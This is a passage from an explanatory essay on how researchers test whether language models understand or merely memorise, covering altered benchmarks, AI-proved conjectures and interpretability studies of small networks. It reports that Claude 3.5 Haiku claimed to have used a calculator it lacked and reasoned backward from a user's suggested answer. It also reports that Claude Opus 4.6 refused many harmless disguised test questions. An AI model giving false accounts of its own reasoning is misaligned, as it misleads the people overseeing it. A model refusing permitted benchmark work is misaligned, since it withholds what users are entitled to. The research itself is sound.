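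The other tasks followed the same pattern. When the knights and bishops swapped starting places in chess, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 88% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model correctly predicted the results of 74% of ordinary Python programs, but only 25% when the prompt said that list items were numbered from 1 instead of 0.

People would probably slow down in base nine too. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people would get the sums right if they had enough time. Changing a rule also usually makes the task a little harder. For instance, transposing a tune into another key may take a musician an extra step.

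### School problems with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes to 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 new problems that needed the same steps as the originals. In another version, they added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

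| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and don't reason formally. The third column provides little support for this. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and the smaller models' drops are uncertain because the original scores come from only 100 questions. Phi-3 mini, for example, fell 4.3 percentage points from 85%, but that 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that a more suitable statistical test finds no significant drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions.

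The drops in the last column are far too large to be due to chance. But a pupil may reasonably assume that an examiner mentions a fact for a reason, and some of the added clauses make the question unclear. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A careful person might take the donation into account, although the intended answer ignores it. The kiwi problem is clearer, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

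### How newer models cope with altered questions

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 school problems, altered them in seven ways and strengthened each change in steps. Irrelevant material caused a collapse in only one of the models tested, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. The stronger models also mostly handled rewording and format changes. So the failure that Mirzadeh and colleagues found in every model in 2024 was not a permanent limit of language models.

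*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on disguised versions of harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The 13 disguises included spelling each word backwards, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, and alternating the words of two different problems. The prompt always explained how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the disguised questions. Models with downloadable weights did much worse, and one model's accuracy fell by 54% on average.

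These small drops show that the best models can solve a problem even when it doesn't look familiar. They are weaker evidence against recall, because a model that undoes the disguise can then recall the original solution, which has been on the internet since the competition. Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers, which prevents recall of the final answer but not of the steps. Wu and colleagues changed the rules, which can make a remembered procedure give the wrong answer, so success on their problems is stronger evidence of a general method.

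### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a new puzzle in a way the puzzle's designer didn't foresee. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues asked three models from 2025 for the rule as well as the answer, and classified each rule as the intended one, one that fitted the examples in an unintended way, or one that didn't fit them.

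In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received the colours as numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the rule is fragile because it depends on the size of the numbers, which were only labels for colours. For example, if the row is 3, 5, 8, the middle number is 5, which is also the second smallest. If the row is instead 5, 3, 8, the middle number is 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

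| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% of them |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

o3 produced correct grids slightly more often than people did, but the last column suggests that it more often did so without using the intended rule, so grid accuracy alone may overstate its abstract reasoning. When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, grid accuracy understated their reasoning instead. o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the picture puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%.

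The comparison with people is less reliable than it looks. About 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been unintended rules, which is unlikely, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, about the same as o3's. People also saw pictures, so they couldn't have used the colour numbers. The model may not have used the rule it stated to get its answer, although Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they checked.

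It is also unclear what makes a rule wrong, because a few examples fit many rules and the designer chooses the one that people find natural. A model that picks another rule has not necessarily reasoned badly. But the difference matters to someone who wants the model to handle further cases as a person would, since the rules will eventually give different answers.

One way to find out without relying on the stated rule is to have the model solve more cases. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, each with ten test grids that follow the same rule. They tested only models with downloadable weights. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

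If a model with a 63.5% success rate made its mistakes at random, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles (0.635^10 ≈ 0.01). If it either found the rule and applied it perfectly or failed completely, it would get all ten right on 63.5%. The real result, 24%, is between the two, so these models seem to have found a rule that works for some puzzles, and on many others to have had a partly correct rule or made mistakes applying a correct one. Mondorf and colleagues tested much weaker models than the best now available, so we can infer little about those from the 24%.

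### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Teachers often accept a good definition as a sign that a pupil understands a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this works for people but may not work for models.

They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. For a haiku, the texts would include possible definitions and poems. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and all her own haikus wrong. One can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, so that anyone who misunderstands the concept in a human way will get at least one wrong. If a person's *f* agrees with *f*\* on the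 keystone, it agrees on all other relevant text too.

This guarantee covers only human misunderstandings. A model might have another interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on every keystone question but differs elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

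To measure how common this is, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to write examples and to edit them:

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
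| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ because the scoring doubles the error rate for judging examples. A model that guesses gets half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so doubling gives guessing a score of 1. The scale is legitimate but easy to misread. The models made fewer mistakes judging examples than on the other two tasks, but a reader who sees 0.55 may think that this was their worst task and that they were wrong more than half the time.

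A second, automatic test uses the same doubling. A model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and then graded its own answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time, and the reported rate, 0.62, is double that. Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the potemkin rate, but it does not show that at least 62% of the answers were wrong.

Another difficulty is that the formal definition counts a single wrong answer as a potemkin, so a poet who can define a sonnet but once miscounts a line has potemkin understanding of sonnets. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who can give a correct definition wouldn't make the errors the models made. It would be more convincing to measure how often such people make mistakes on the same tasks, which would also help distinguish slips from misunderstanding. Some of the psychology questions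 also asked whether posts on an internet forum showed a particular bias, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

Even without the doubling, a 40% error rate is high for a model that has just given the right definition. For these models, all from early 2025 or before, a correct definition was weak evidence that the model could use the concept. That isn't surprising, since definitions of well-known concepts appear many times in training data. The study doesn't measure how often models from late 2026 fail in this way.

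### Getting it right every time

The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires 16 correct answers in a row across four versions of a question. Some drop is likely on such a measure, but its size depends on whether the mistakes are random.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, got 97.8% of single tries right. If its mistakes had been random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did so 92.4% of the time, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across the 18 models, though, only about half the shortfall on average came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

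A model that lacked a skill altogether should fail all four versions of a question. But when one of the 12 best models had trouble with a set, it usually had trouble with only one version and solved the other three on every run. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question, which accounted for 78 failed runs, while the other three questions together accounted for 11. The testers had checked that the four versions needed the same reasoning, but one evidently contained an unintended difficulty for models. The testers had also kept only versions that some earlier model had failed, which made such isolated difficulties more likely.

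About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as by miscounting overlapping objects. More reasoning helped much less on vision tasks than on mathematical and symbolic ones. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score on the strict measure rose from 55% to 97.5% for mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for vision.

People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on the picture questions and worst on mathematics and logic, where the models were strongest. Mancoridis and colleagues' general point is that if models fail in different places from people, an exam designed around human mistakes can miss the mistakes that models make. This result supports that point better than the rates they report.

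### Problems that nobody had solved

All these experiments use questions whose answers the examiner already knows, so the answer or the method may have been in the model's training data. Open problems in mathematics remove much of this doubt. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) and *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (*Hindustan Times*, 2026) describe the result. It also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

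On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The theorem compares two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The two formulas look almost alike, and for a 20-by-20 table each has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. A shortcut computes the determinant in only a few thousand steps. The theorem implies that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

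The models can't have recalled these proofs, because none existed before. Specialists had looked for them for decades, and a known proof of either result would have been famous. The models surely used methods and smaller results from the mathematical literature, as any mathematician does, but nobody had combined them into a proof. The reply to Block suggested this kind of request, one whose answer nobody could have prepared.

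Blind luck isn't a serious alternative either. If a proof were only 1,000 symbols long and used an alphabet of 50 symbols, there would be 50^1000, or about 10^1699, possible texts of that length. A program that tried them at random would never finish, even with a perfect checker. The models must somehow have narrowed down the possibilities enormously.

In most tests, text is only a sign of some other ability. A model may describe a surgical operation perfectly and be unable to perform it. A proof is different because writing a correct proof of a theorem is proving it. The proofs of both results also exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against fixed rules of logic. So the objection that readers supply the meaning doesn't count against the capability, because the check doesn't depend on a sympathetic reader who might overlook a gap. People still have to check that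 the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that is much easier than checking a long proof.

The success therefore shows that these systems can prove some very hard theorems, but not how often they succeed, since a finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed.

If understanding means grasping how the parts of a subject connect, then finding a proof that had escaped specialists for decades is about the strongest behavioural evidence of it possible, because a system without that grasp would be extremely unlikely to find one. Block could still ask whether the system's processing has the richness he thought intelligence needs, but a lookup table is no longer a plausible account of that processing. Searle would not be persuaded, because he thought no output could show understanding.

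The evidence also covers only a particular subject. Proving a theorem about waves doesn't show that a model knows anything about the sea. A person who proved the local smoothing conjecture could certainly count the mugs in a photograph, but Kelly and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume the same of a model.

An examiner could learn more by altering the question, as in the simpler experiments. The determinant does have a shortcut, so any correct proof that the permanent lacks one must fail when the determinant replaces the permanent. The examiner could ask the model which step would fail and why. Woodward's idea of understanding calls for answers to what-if questions of this kind. A model that found the proof but couldn't answer would have a real capability but an incomplete understanding of what it had done.

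### Physics as it stood in 1911

Someone trying to prove a conjecture already knows what to prove. Scientists often have to decide what the question is as well, and may need new concepts before they can state an answer. *'It's Soon'* (*The Free Press Journal*, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

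The date is well chosen because many of the ideas and observations behind general relativity already existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and was working on gravity. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. But nobody had put these together, so a system trained on the texts of the time couldn't find general relativity in them.

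The test would be hard to run fairly. The developers would have to keep out every later text, including modern introductions to old books and misdated scans. Current models train on far more text than exists from before 1911, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little to learn from. The examiners would also know the answer. If they prompted the system to think about curved space, or picked the one familiar theory out of thousands of attempts, they would be supplying part of the answer, much as von Osten did for his horse. The system would have to choose its own best theory and state what that theory predicts.

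A system's prediction of how far the sun's gravity bends starlight would be especially informative. In 1911 Einstein calculated half the value that his finished theory, general relativity, gives. A system that merely repeated the physics of its training data would probably give the 1911 figure, while one that had found general relativity should give twice as much and be able to explain where the other half comes from.

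## Does the model use general methods or special-case rules?

A program can recognise leap years in several ways. It can apply the full rule, under which a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. It can check only whether the year is divisible by 4, or it can use a list of the leap years from 1901 to 2099. All three methods give the same answer for every year in that range. For 2100, which is not a leap year, the full rule is right, the shorter rule is wrong and the list has no entry.

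A language model that answers well may have learned one method that covers a whole subject, or many rules that each cover a small part of it. Anyone who agrees with Block that the process matters will want to know which. The difference also matters to people who rely on controlled tests or success rates, because the two kinds of model will fail in different places.

Most of the experiments use a small network trained on a single task. Researchers know exactly what a correct representation of that task would be, so they can check whether the network has learned one. The results show what training on prediction can produce, but they are weaker evidence about what any particular large model does.

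### A game board learned from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to continue lists of moves from 20 million random games. The lists contained only the names of squares, and the network received no rules or description of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards.

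To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began on C5, one of the four possible opening squares. The error rate was still only 0.02%. They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A flexible probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about a quarter on an untrained network.

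Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, so it was unclear how much the flexible probe was computing itself rather than reading from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this doubt by showing that linear probes work well when they are trained to identify which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than which are black or white.

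The strongest evidence came from changing the activations. Li and colleagues altered them until the probe read a different colour on one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the network had ignored the change. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce. A network that only associated lists of moves with likely next moves would have had no basis for predicting moves on those boards, because no list leads to them.

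The network keeps a record of the board and uses it, but it may work out that record piecemeal. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the write-up of a 2024 research project, found evidence of many independent rules that each deal with a small part of the board. For example, if the opponent has just played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, a rule might mark B4 as the opponent's. The researchers thought the network probably had only this collection of rules, though they couldn't exclude a single compact procedure. A later post, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, gives mild evidence that the rules don't correspond neatly to single neurons.

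A reader of the 2024 write-up suggested in a comment that a collection of rules may be close to the best this network could do. A person can move a finger along a row until she reaches one of her own discs, but the network has only eight layers, so it can repeat a step only a limited number of times and may need a separate rule for each case. There are 960 combinations of a playable square, a direction and a number of trapped discs. A network with a correct rule for each of them would turn over the right discs in every game, as would a player who knows the one-sentence rule.

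*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board from them too, so the original result was not limited to one small network.

### Programs for a simulated robot

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested whether a network could learn what instructions do from text that never explains them. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. They trained the network on programs made from five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each program followed five pairs of grids, written as text, showing the robot's world before and after the program ran. The text never showed the grid partway through a program.

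After training on 500,000 examples, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle, at each step of the program the network was writing. The best probe scored 82.3%.

This score could be misleading, because the activations might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to follow them itself. The usual control, training a probe on random labels, can't rule this out, because following instructions wouldn't produce random labels. So Jin and Rinard kept the same programs and activations but changed what the instructions meant. In one version, they swapped left and right. In another, they gave all five instructions new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would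 have been under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict that. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones.

| Type of probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

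Every probe did worse with the changed meanings. The drop was smaller for the larger probe network, which can compute more itself. It was also small when only left and right were swapped, because the robot's new path is then mostly a mirror image of the real one and so is easy to derive from it.

The network's activations therefore contain some information about what the programs do. But Jin and Rinard changed the meanings and not the activations, so they didn't show that the network uses this information when it writes programs. The probes' scores rose closely in step with the share of correct programs during the second half of training. This suggests that the network uses the information, but two things can improve together without one causing the other.

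The result does count against one of Bender and Koller's claims. As Jin and Rinard point out, Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to interpret the tests. This network's developers had not done that.

### From memorising to a compact method

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a small network changed from memorising answers to calculating them. The network's task was addition modulo 113, in which one subtracts 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 is 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but got most of the others wrong, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy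 on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The method the network had learned resembles adding on a clock, which is addition modulo 12. To add 8 and 7, turn the hand to 8, which is 240° from the top, and then turn it another 210°. The total is 450°, or a full turn plus 90°, so the hand points to 3. The network doesn't store angles as such. It stores their sines and cosines, and combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

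cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

With *A* = 240° and *B* = 210°, the cosine is (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0 and the sine is (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1, allowing for rounding. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 on the clock. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The score is 1 for the answer 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9.

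On a single clock with 113 numbers, neighbouring answers would score almost the same as the correct one. The network avoids this by using five clocks at once, on which adding 1 moves the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places respectively, instead of one. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the computation. Without the five clocks, the network did no better than chance. Removing only the other wave patterns slightly improved its performance. They also found that the general method developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who tested the network on new pairs shortly before the jump would have concluded that it had only memorised answers, although most of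 the general method was already there.

This removal depends on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Networks trained without such a penalty did not make the change. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the process as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. The general circuit wins because it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights.

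Grokking shows that a network can replace memorised answers with a general method, but it doesn't show that language models usually do. A language model doesn't normally see the same small set of examples thousands of times, and most subjects have no solution as neat as the clock method. Even for modular addition, different networks learn different methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes the clock method and a less familiar one called "Pizza", and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that one network can run several methods in parallel. *Clustering and Alignment* also reports that researchers studying ordinary addition of longer numbers found that small transformers handle each digit position separately and use different methods for different positions.

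### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar mixture in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it uses two paths at the same time. One estimates the sum. The other works out the last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

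The estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum, because the possible answers that end in 5 are ten apart. An estimate of 92, for example, is enough to choose 95 over 85 or 105.

It's hard to call this either a general method or a set of special cases. The last-digit path works like a table of at most 100 pairs of digits, but it applies to whole numbers of any length. Children learn almost the same table before they learn to carry. The path that estimates the size is less certain to work for numbers much larger than those in the experiment.

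When someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1. This method is correct, but the researchers did not find Claude using it. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, and learned to do arithmetic separately, by practicing predicting the answers.

Such explanations are also only text, so they need checking. In another experiment, the researchers asked the same model for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found only what looked like a guess, with no sign of a calculation. When a user suggested an answer to a hard problem of this kind, the model worked backward from it to find intermediate steps. But its explanations can be accurate, as its written steps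 for the square root of 0.64 matched what happened inside it.

The researchers' method captures only part of what happens in the model and might have missed a carrying mechanism, so a behavioural test could help. Forgetting to carry makes the answer 10 too low, and only in sums that need carrying, whereas a bad estimate can make it 10 too high or too low in any sum. If Claude sometimes answered 69 or 89 instead of 79 to 32 + 47, which needs no carrying, that would fit the two paths better than its own account.

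### Directions through Manhattan

The Othello and Karel networks had learned more than their answers alone could prove. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for the opposite, a network that gives good answers despite a poor grasp of its subject. They trained networks only on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, without the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each set of directions consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west".

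One network trained on the shortest routes between places. When asked for new routes, it found the shortest one 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal turn, always leaving a possible way to the destination. They did the same with a network that had trained on randomly wandering routes. The table shows how often each network still produced a valid route:

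| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The fall from 99% to 69% is worse than it looks. The shortest routes averaged about 40 turns, so if each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, only about a third of rides will include one (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33). The network must have failed on nearly all of those rides, where a person who knew the streets could have found another way.

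The network trained on random routes did much better, but Vafa and colleagues doubted that it had a proper map either. When they drew the map implied by its directions, some streets ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they added the same proportion of random mistakes to correct directions, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so the number of mistakes alone didn't explain the impossible streets. In another test, they took pairs of routes that had reached the same intersection and were headed for the same destination. Any legal continuation of one route should also be legal for the other, but the network treated the two consistently only about half the time.

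In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside this second network and reached a different conclusion: it contained a very accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also changed the taxi's recorded position to an intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of the scenes used for this comparison, compared with 8% for a randomly chosen position and 0% without the change. The network also had a kind of compass that pointed towards the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

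According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes mistakes because it loses track of its current position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. Its training data included almost no long rides that were still far from their destination. On such rides, the signal for the current position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This also explains why the map that Vafa and colleagues drew looked so odd, since they had to treat every misplaced turn as a street.

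Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of stress-test rides without illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of successful detours from 63% to 72%. The improvement supports the explanation that losing the position causes failures, but more than a quarter of detours still failed, so it is probably not the only cause.

Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections from the activations of the network trained on shortest routes with the same accuracy. The original conclusion still holds for that network, which gave excellent directions without having learned the map. The difference came mainly from the training routes. A network trained only on the best routes can do well without learning what happens away from them.

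### Orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by gravity, a force that also accounts for falling objects and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that Newton identified. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly.

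They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it a small number of correct examples. A network that already used Newton's law should have needed little help, since the force follows directly from the masses and the distance:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The network's force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different law to the predictions for each sample of solar systems. In one sample, the predicted force varied with cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned rules for particular tasks rather than a single law.

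However, a network can predict orbits by a good method that doesn't use force, and Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a better-designed network does this. They first identified a handicap in the original network, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, the network had no information about which tokens stood for nearby places, and it never learned this accurately, which made it hard to discover a law about distance. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to past positions during training so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes.

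They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100, they could read the size and shape of the ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true.

Newton's method can predict a planet's next position from its last two. The difference between them gives the planet's current motion, and the force determines how that motion will change. Suppose a planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is at (1, 0) 0.2 units of time later, in units where gravity produces an acceleration of 1/*r*² towards the sun. If it kept moving in a straight line, it would be at (1.020, 0.199) after another 0.2 units. Gravity pulls it towards the sun by about 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199). The planet's true position on a circular orbit is the same to three decimal places.

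The network with 100 positions had learned one general method, Kepler's rather than Newton's. It also predicted orbits more accurately than the network with two positions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. So a training goal that rewards only accurate prediction may favour the method that explains less. The study doesn't show that Vafa and colleagues' own network fitted ellipses. It also probed the activations without changing them, so it gives weaker evidence of what the networks used than the teleporting experiment does.

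Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello networks further to reproduce the whole board. The networks often got some squares wrong, but the mistaken board often allowed the same next moves as the real one. They took this as a sign that such networks represent legal moves rather than the board. But Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Manhattan network, which also had an accurate map. It stores intersections with the same legal turns in similar patterns, which made many of its errors harmless because confusing two such intersections still led to a legal turn. So a network can group situations by which moves are possible and still represent how they differ.

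Both 2026 studies went back to small networks trained for a single task. In an October 2026 overview, van Duijn and colleagues describe the evidence about models' internal pictures of the world as growing, but their examples of changing such a picture and seeing the output change are both studies of Othello. Researchers still know much more about what the largest current models can do than about how the models do it.

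### Does understanding require a single method?

People seldom use one method for a whole subject. Somebody adding 36 and 59 in her head might add 60 and take away 1. She would probably remember the answer to 6 + 9, and use a pencil for longer numbers. We would still say she understands addition. She knows that her methods have to agree, so if one gave 95 and another 85, she would look for the mistake.

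Having a single general method isn't enough for understanding either. Suppose a network predicts a planet's path by continuing the Kepler ellipse through its past positions. This works for every undisturbed orbit, but the network can't predict what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would just escape. The network would predict that the planet keeps orbiting, because its past positions contain no sign of the change.

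If understanding means grasping how the parts of a subject connect, then whether a system's rules cover the subject and fit together matters more than how many rules it has. The orbit network fails this test because it implied a different law of gravity for each sample, and those laws can't all be true. The two paths Claude uses to add pass it for small sums, because each provides information the other lacks.

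Someone who thinks understanding means seeing the principle behind the cases will object that a system with 960 separate rules for Othello has missed that they are all the same rule. This is partly right. A person who knows the one-sentence rule could start playing on a 10-by-10 board immediately, while the list of 960 rules doesn't cover the new squares. But the system could still handle any position on the ordinary board, so it makes sense to say that it understands the game on that board but not the principle.

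The number of rules also affects how much testing a system needs. If researchers find a compact method in a network and confirm that the network relies on it, they have reason to expect correct answers to sums nobody has tried. A system that uses many separate rules has to be tested on each part of the board, because success in one part is little evidence of success in another.

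## What does a failure show?

A pianist may play wrong notes because she doesn't know the piece, because the piano has a broken key, or because she knows the piece but plays carelessly. A language model may likewise give a wrong answer because it lacks the skill, because something in the test gets in its way, or because it has the skill but isn't disposed to use it on that occasion.

A pass and a failure on the same test can therefore differ in strength as evidence. In the earlier invented example, a model passes the leaked test with probability 0.9 if it has the skill and 0.8 if it doesn't. A pass multiplies the odds that it has the skill by only 1.125, but a failure halves them (0.1 / 0.2). An obstacle in the test makes a pass the stronger evidence. Suppose the wording is so confusing that a model passes with probability 0.2 if it has the skill and 0.01 if it doesn't. A pass now multiplies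 the odds by 20, while a failure lowers them by only about a fifth (0.8 / 0.99).

### Comparable conditions

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should compare the failures of people and machines only when both face similar constraints. Image classifiers, for example, sometimes label a meaningless pattern as a familiar object, which seems very unlike human vision. But a classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list, while a person can say that the picture shows nothing. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the machine's labels, people tended to pick the same one as the machine.

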